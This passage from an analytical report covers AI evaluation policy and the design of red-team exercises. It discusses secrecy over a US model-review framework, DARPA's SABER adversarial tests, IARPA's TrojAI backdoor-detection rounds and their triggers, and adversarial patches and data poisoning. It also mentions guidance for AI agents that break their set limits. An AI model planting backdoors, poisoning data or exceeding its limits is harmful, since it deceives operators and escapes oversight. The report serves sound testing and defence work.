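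Semafor's columnist also doubts that the government is hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe and most of the expertise is in private companies. The framework may be immature and have little in it. That may be true, but it is hardly a reason to keep the framework secret. If the tests are weak and the government published them, outside researchers could help improve them and the public would know not to rely on them.

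The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House in a letter to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Semafor's column compares the framework with drug approval and car-safety testing, neither of which relies on secret methods.

On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* on a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has also criticised the framework. The allegations are about what secrecy would make possible, and nobody has shown that such manipulation or corruption has happened.

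Much of the disagreement would disappear if the White House kept the test questions secret but published the procedure, including who conducts a review, how long it takes, who sees the weights and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. Smaller developers would benefit most. According to Semafor, the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies presumably know what it requires, while companies that weren't consulted have to guess. The reviews may not affect many other developers, however, since Politico's sources expected them to cover only the leading products of US developers.

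### The end of CAISI's public reports

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). No written instruction has become public, but later events support the report. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the national cyber director and another White House official about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

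The public no longer sees the centre's evaluations of particular models, but the centre still publishes advice. On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten recommended practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break the limits set for them, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes. By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

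The reported reason for the pause has become harder to accept, because the agencies finished the framework by August and the reports had still not resumed by November. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold test results for an unreleased American model, but a poor one for a Chinese model that anyone can download. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) singled out as valuable the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its research on security vulnerabilities. An American company could have used those reports to choose between models.

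GAO's November report included its conclusions and the limits of its method, but withheld the prompts, the ways around the safeguards and the names of the models in its detailed findings. CAISSI could make a similar compromise for released models, though it would have to be more careful when even a general conclusion reveals classified information.

The centre is also in a weak position to insist on publishing. According to the Associated Press, it has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year. Officials fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings, while others hope that closer contact with the president will bring more money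 and attention. Outsiders would find it hard to judge either view without published evaluations.

### Britain's access to American models

The UK's AISI has routinely tested American models before release, by agreement with the developers. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI first. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports.

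Later that month, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

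The US official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looks like an exception because AISI tested it before its release, but OpenAI had also submitted it for American review and may have done so first. It is also unclear whether the request explains why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, since Politico's report came more than three weeks after the model's launch. The order gives the US government access before "other trusted partners" but doesn't mention foreign governments, and it leaves the arrangement voluntary.

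The American argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, anyone with a copy or an account can use it to find them, and a few weeks' delay gives defenders time to fix them. In July, AISI failed to keep its test agents away from outsiders, which could have been another reason for caution, though no report says it was.

Britain runs much of the same software as the United States, so a delay leaves British defenders exposed while American ones prepare. The United States also loses a second assessment that it doesn't pay for. AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's, according to the Associated Press. Two teams asking different questions are also likely to find more than one would.

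The White House reversed the decision within weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Spokespersons for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when it published *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

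## Realism against experimental control

Organisers have to decide how much freedom to give the attackers, whether the target is a vehicle or a chatbot. More freedom makes the exercise more like a real attack but makes the result harder to explain.

A result has external validity if it holds in real use as well as in the test. It has internal validity if the testers know what caused it. Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h on Monday without an attack and 16 km/h on Tuesday, after the red team has put painted boards beside the track. If it rained on Tuesday, the rain may have caused the slowdown instead of the boards, so the result has little internal validity. The testers could instead alternate runs with and without boards on one dry, level track. They would then know how the boards affected the vehicle there, but not whether the boards would have the same effect on a muddy hillside.

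Realism and experimental control usually compete for range time, but not always. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes an F-35 fighter simulator that let testers stage realistic battles with more threats than they could reproduce in the open air. In that respect the simulator was more realistic than a flight test, and its battles should also be easier to repeat.

### Laboratory results as an upper bound

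Bastian's solicitation treats laboratory results as "a large upper bound" on what attacks can do, because researchers often assume that an attacker has the model's weights and exact control over a single image. Nobody knows whether attacks reach that bound in practice.

In road-sign tests on commercial cars, attacks that had often transferred between models in the original papers rarely worked.

But the argument relies on an assumption about attacks that nobody has tried. Let L(a) be the damage that attack a does in the laboratory and F(a) the damage it does in the field. To get an upper bound on what an enemy can do, testers need

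F(a) ≤ L(a)

for every attack the enemy could use, and they know L(a) only for the attacks they have tested. Suppose a laboratory tries three patches, and the best one makes the model miss 60% of rocks. That figure says nothing about an enemy who feeds the vehicle a false position instead.

An attack can also do more damage in the field than in the laboratory. At dusk, a model may barely recognise a rock, so a pattern that was too weak under laboratory lamps might be enough to hide it. Laboratory tests also tend to count wrong labels, whereas SABER measures lost speed, so an attack that fools the model on only a few pictures could slow a whole run if it leaves a false obstacle in the vehicle's map.

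Attackers also adapt to the defence they face. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) tests this on two standard small-image datasets, using every combination of fixed and adaptive attacks and defences, including scenarios where both sides learn at once. A defence's score against a fixed attack does not limit how successful an attack trained to beat that defence can be.

Bastian's bound is therefore best read as an estimate for known attacks. It's still useful for deciding which attacks to test on the range, since an attack that fails with full access and clean inputs is usually a poor use of a 20-minute run.

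### Tests with fixed tasks

An earlier US programme, DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), put control first. It looked for defences against attacks such as adversarial patches and data poisoning. It produced Armory, a software test bed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence with recorded settings, so another laboratory can repeat the test. Because the attacks run in software, such a test can't show whether an enemy could get a patch in front of a vehicle's camera or break into the store of training data.

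TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, concentrated on the narrower problem of detecting whether someone had hidden a backdoor (or "trojan") in a trained model. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), research teams under contract wrote the detectors, and a test team at NIST prepared the models and ran the submitted detectors on them. NIST kept the test models to itself so that developers couldn't tune their detectors to them.

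Each round had a training set for the developers, a test set and a holdout set. A second hidden set is useful because a developer who submits many versions and keeps the best may do well on the test set partly by luck. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), almost half the models in each set had a backdoor, and each model came with a few clean examples of its training data. The triggers included pixel patterns and Instagram filters, and some worked only on a certain texture or in a certain part of the picture. The models and attacks became more complex from round to round.

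NIST also planned each dataset as an experiment on what makes backdoors hard to find. If it had used small triggers only in large models, for example, it couldn't have told whether the small triggers or the large models made the detectors fail. A test team that builds its own models can separate such factors by building models with every combination of them.

*Cassandra* (2020) reports that its detector led the leaderboard for the opening round in June 2020, with an area under the curve of 0.983 against 0.958 for the best rival entry. The area under the curve is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a backdoor a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The detector found 96% of the backdoored models, and 99% of the models it flagged had a backdoor. The opening round was the programme's simplest task, so these results are weak evidence about the harder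 rounds that followed.

Cassandra's figures are also weak evidence about real use, because false alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. The figures are consistent with a test in which it wrongly flagged one in 100 clean models. If only one model in 100 had a backdoor, about half the alarms from a detector with the same error rates would be false. False alarms matter more for Anthropic's nuclear classifier for the same reason, because what it looks for is rare.

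TrojAI tested backdoor detection rather than the whole attack. The test team inserted the backdoors itself, so nobody had to break into a database or show the trigger to a moving camera. An army buying a detector would still need to know whether its staff would run it on every new model and how they would respond to an alarm.

### Cyber attacks during military exercises

The Pentagon's cyber assessments are at the realistic end of the range. Congress directed DOT&E to carry them out during major exercises, and the programme has existed since fiscal year 2003. Red teams play the enemy's cyber force while a combatant command, one of the headquarters that run US military operations, practises its missions. Assessors then judge how well the command could continue those missions.

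DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers assessments at nine combatant commands and four armed services in fiscal year 2023. Most of these organisations had effective defences at the edge of their networks but often struggled against intruders who got past them, and red teams that did so generally succeeded at the expense of the command's mission. Relatively simple attacks that carried malicious code in radio signals critically disrupted missions. A laboratory test of one computer could have found some of the technical flaws, but it could not have shown how a headquarters copes when several systems fail during an operation.

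Even these exercises aren't fully realistic. Commanders don't generally allow a red team to degrade the network as badly as an enemy might, partly because other people depend on it. Specialists translate the red team's successes into effects on the mission, and exercise controllers write those effects into the scenario, so the damage to the mission is partly a matter of judgement. Intelligence about the most advanced enemies is often too highly classified for the assessment teams to use in full. The red teams are also short of staff, a problem that the previous year's edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* also describes.

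Changes from one exercise to the next are also difficult to explain. DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better in later assessments, and credited the recommendations it makes each time. This is plausible, but the red teams lost many experienced members over the same years, so some of the improvement could have come from weaker attacks. To separate the two effects, DOT&E would need to keep some attacks the same from year to year.

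DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes Navy ships that reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them. DOT&E attributes the increase to a defence team on board and to instructions that the team had sent out beforehand. The crews might also have reported more because they expected an attack or because the red team was easier to notice. A comparison with similar ships that had no defence team would help distinguish these explanations, but a navy preparing ships for deployment has good reasons not to withhold that support from half of them.

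In other events, red teams and defenders work together, and the defenders fix weaknesses almost as soon as the red team finds them. This practice, called purple teaming, is a sensible way to improve a network quickly. But the network changes every few hours, so nobody can say how often the original would have withstood the attack.

Testers at an operational site sometimes can't get the data they need. In February 2025, the air force carried out a cyber assessment at a working air operations centre. According to DOT&E, the centre had a new version of its software, but operational constraints, system administration decisions and poor support from the programme office prevented the test team from collecting usable data on it.

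These assessments have mostly involved conventional networks. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E was still developing methods for AI and held tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an attack instead of carrying it out. In October 2024, it took part in an event that paired attacking and defending AI tools, but only one of the 17 special assessments it listed for fiscal year 2025 was on AI.

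Military tests often fall short on realism, control or both. Of the 252 operational and live-fire tests conducted in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, DOT&E's *Executive Summary* rates 167 as adequate, 61 as partially adequate and 24 as inadequate. The reasons it gives for the 2024 shortfalls include too little data for rigorous analysis and a failure to test against all the relevant threats.

### Design of experiments

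Statisticians developed design of experiments to get as much information as possible from a limited number of runs. DOT&E supports it for that reason, and Bastian's slides list it as SABER's approach to evaluation.

Organisers first choose the factors they will vary and the levels, or settings, of each factor. For example, they might test four levels of attacker access, in sun and in shade, on three kinds of terrain. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations, or 48 runs if they try each one twice. All 48 runs help to measure the effect of every factor, with 12 runs at each level of access, 24 in each kind of light and 16 on each terrain. Testing each factor in its own 48-run experiment would take 144 runs. Combining the factors also shows whether they interact, for instance if a board works well in sunlight but not at all in shade.

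Repeating the same combination is called replication, and it shows how much the results vary by chance. The organisers also run the combinations in random order, so that a drying track or a tiring driver doesn't favour one of them. If they know in advance that something will matter, such as rain, they can use blocking. They divide the runs into wet and dry blocks, try every combination in each, and compare wet runs only with wet runs.

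All of this assumes that the testers decide what happens in each run, but a red team with free play makes many of those decisions itself.

| Element of the design | What it is for | What a free-playing red team does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and levels | The organisers know what differs between runs | Changes the board, its position and the time of day together, or uses an attack that nobody listed |
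| Replication | Repeated runs show the role of chance | Drops an attack after one failure, and improves a successful one before using it again |
| Random order | Spreads wear, weather and practice evenly | Chooses its own moment and can't forget what it learned yesterday |
| Blocking | Compares runs made in similar conditions | Attacks only at sunset, leaving no attacked runs at noon to compare |
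| Stable target | Every run tests the same system | Leaves altered files behind, or prompts the blue team to change the software |

Learning is a particular problem for SABER's comparison of access levels, because a team that works through all four must start with the most restricted. Suppose practice alone lets the team slow the vehicle by an extra 0.5 km/h each day. If the team spends one day at each level, white-box access will look 1.5 km/h more damaging than hidden-box access, even if the weights don't help the team at all.

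Using separate teams for each access level would avoid this, but teams differ in skill. With only one team per level, the organisers could not tell whether a result came from the access or the team, however many runs they did. They would need to randomly assign several teams to each level, but SABER has a limited supply of contractors.

Bastian's slide on design of experiments lists five characteristics on which the ground vehicle and the drone differ: viewpoint, lighting, sensors, freedom of movement and the directions from which an attack can reach them. He argues that this variety should make the tactics applicable to new systems. But because the two machines differ on all five at once, if an attack works on the vehicle and not on the drone, the comparison can't show whether the viewpoint, the extra sensors or the predictable path made the difference. The slide is a reasonable argument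 for choosing two very different targets, but it isn't yet an experimental design, since it doesn't specify the number of runs, their order or a plan for repeating them. DARPA may have settled these details since.

### How many runs a comparison needs

In the drone exercise, DARPA wants to know how far an attack lowers the mission success rate. Suppose the drone normally succeeds in 80% of missions and the attack reduces this to 50%. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

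n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 39 runs with the attack and 39 without. Testing four levels of access and a condition with no attack would need 5 × 39 = 195 runs, or about 28 a day in a seven-day event. The range can probably support only 10 to 20 a day, depending on how long each reset takes.

The table shows the approximate chance of detecting the same fall with the runs that fit into a week.

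| Conditions, including no attack | 70 runs in the week | 140 runs in the week |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 38% | 66% |
| Three | 57% | 87% |
| Two | 76% | 97% |

With five conditions and slow resets, the testers would probably miss an attack that makes the drone fail half its missions. They might then report no significant effect, which a hurried reader could take as evidence that the drone resists the attack.

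Even 195 runs would be too few for some of the questions DARPA wants to answer. If the testers compare four kinds of attack with the same unattacked runs, the risk of at least one false alarm rises from 5% to as much as 20%. To keep it at 5% overall, they need about 55 runs per condition, or 275 in total. These comparisons test only whether each attack has any effect. If black-box access reduces the success rate to 50% and white-box access reduces it to 40%, the testers need nearly 400 runs at each level of access to detect the difference reliably.

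The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a white-box team designs one board and the organisers fly the drone past it 39 times. They will learn a lot about that board, but little about white-box access, because another board by the same team might have worked much better or worse. If ρ is the correlation between runs that use the same board, m runs per board are worth only

1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

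as much as independent runs. With an invented ρ of 0.2, 39 runs past one board are worth about 4.5 independent ones. If the team makes 13 boards and the organisers test each three times, the same 39 runs are worth about 28. Paint is cheap compared with a week on a range, so more designs and fewer repeats would usually be the better choice.

### Getting more from fewer runs

The simplest way to save time is to test fewer conditions. An exercise that compares no attack, hidden-box access and white-box access leaves out two of DARPA's four access levels, but has a good chance of detecting a large effect if resets are fast. The organisers can test the other two levels at a later event, but would need new unattacked runs if the software or terrain had changed.

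Testers can also reduce the number of runs they need by measuring performance on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. Suppose the ground vehicle's average speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 km/h. To detect a fall from 20 km/h to 16 km/h, the testers need about 10 runs in each condition, so five conditions fit into 50 runs. If they recorded only whether the vehicle averaged at least 18 km/h, they would need about 15 runs in each. For the drone, they could record the time it takes to find a target or how far it strays from its route, as well as whether the mission succeeded. They still need to record mission success because the other measures may improve while the mission fails, for example if the drone flies quickly and precisely to the wrong building.

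Testers can also run the same course twice in quick succession, once with the attack and once without, and compare each pair. The light, the ruts and the temperature are then nearly the same in both runs. If the attack slows the vehicle by only 2 km/h, testers need about 74 unpaired runs to detect the effect, but only about 13 pairs, or 26 runs, if the speeds within a pair have a correlation of 0.7. They should toss a coin to decide which run of each pair comes first, and clear the vehicle's map between runs. Pairing works badly for attacks with lasting effects, such as poisoned training data, because the effects may carry over into the run without the attack.

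Organisers can use simulation to shorten the list of test conditions before the event. A computer can run hundreds of combinations of factors many times overnight, and the organisers can then test the two or three most important factors at the range. Because the simulator differs from reality, they may drop a factor that matters outdoors. DOT&E wants more simulation in operational testing but insists that testers keep comparing simulated predictions with physical tests.

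### Mixed designs

Organisers can combine realism and experimental control in one exercise. A week could begin with four days of scripted attacks, in which the organisers fix the boards, their positions and the order of the runs, and end with three days of free play. The scripted part would measure a few known attacks, and the free part would give the red team a chance to find something new.

The scripted days should come first because free play may leave the system altered and teaches both teams about each other. But that order gives the red team four days to study the vehicle before free play begins, which a real enemy might not have. Free play also leaves less time for scripted runs. Four days at 10 runs a day allow only 40, enough to compare two conditions with 20 runs each. The organisers would detect a large loss of speed, but could easily miss the drone's fall from 80% to 50%.

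Freezing the software during an event removes another source of confusion. If the blue team also keeps the old version, the organisers can apply the method from *The Adaptive Arms Race* on the range by testing old and new attacks against old and new software. The invented figures below show the vehicle's average speed under attack in km/h, assuming it drives at 20 km/h when not under attack.

| | Software from the first event | Software from the last event |
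|---|---|---|
| Attack tools from the first event | 16 | 18 |
| Attack tools from the last event | 12 | 15 |

The full table shows that the red team's new tools reduce the old software's speed by 4 km/h more than its old tools did, and that the new software recovers 3 km/h of this. Comparing only the first event with the last would show a fall from 16 to 15 km/h and hide most of the red team's improvement. Filling in the full table means that half the runs test software nobody intends to use any more, and that the blue team has to keep the old version working with the current sensors.

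Testers can't freeze a system's version for long. DOT&E expects many AI systems to change throughout their life cycles and wants test methods that adapt with them. A result for a version frozen in June may not apply to the vehicle that soldiers receive in December.

A soldier who knows that the red team is about to attack will watch the drone's video more carefully than she would on an ordinary patrol. To blind the test, the organisers can avoid telling her which runs include an attack and put harmless boards on the course in the others. Someone who doesn't know which runs were attacked could also judge whether each mission succeeded. That would be especially useful in SABER, where the government team assesses its own attacks.

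But blinding can fail, because the safety staff have to know about an attack that might send a drone towards a road, and their behaviour may give it away. The soldier will also soon expect attacks if half the runs include one, while on real patrols she might see one in a hundred missions. Making attacks that rare on the range would leave hardly any attacked runs to analyse.

To simulate a patient enemy in a short exercise, DOT&E has red teams work inside military networks for months beforehand, then hand over the access they gain to the teams that attack during the exercise. One such operation in fiscal year 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams, while exercises and tests usually last one or two weeks. The drawback is that a failure in the exercise may reflect what the earlier team happened to find. The published plans for SABER include no such operation, but DARPA could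 add one by letting the red team start trying to enter the blue team's training pipeline months before the first run.

A reserved final event would work like TrojAI's hidden test sets. The organisers would choose terrain and a software version that the red team had never practised on, and the team would have to finish its toolkit beforehand. This would guard against tools that only work on one familiar bend in the track. But the team couldn't improve its tools that week, and if the tools failed, there would be no later event to find out why.

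These designs suit different questions.

| Design | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks and hidden test sets in software | Which of these defences or detectors does better on this task? | Could an enemy deliver the attack in the field? |
| Scripted runs in random order on a range | How much does this attack slow this version of the vehicle? | What would an enemy try instead? |
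| Old and new attacks against old and new software | Did the attackers or the vehicle improve? | How will the next version perform? |
| Free play | Can this team make the mission fail, and by what route? | How often would it succeed, and which step mattered most? |
| Months of access before an exercise | What can a patient intruder reach without being noticed? | How does this system compare with another? |
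| Reserved final event | Do the finished tools work somewhere new? | If they fail, what went wrong? |

SABER has four events in each exercise, so DARPA could use several of these designs. But it plans to compare the red-team effectiveness score at each event with the baseline. If it calculates the baseline from scripted runs and the final score from free play, part of any change will come from the switch in method. It could avoid this by repeating a short set of scripted runs at every event and using only those runs to measure progress. Each time, the red team would bring its best current board to the same stretch of track, and the vehicle would make the same number of runs with and without it.
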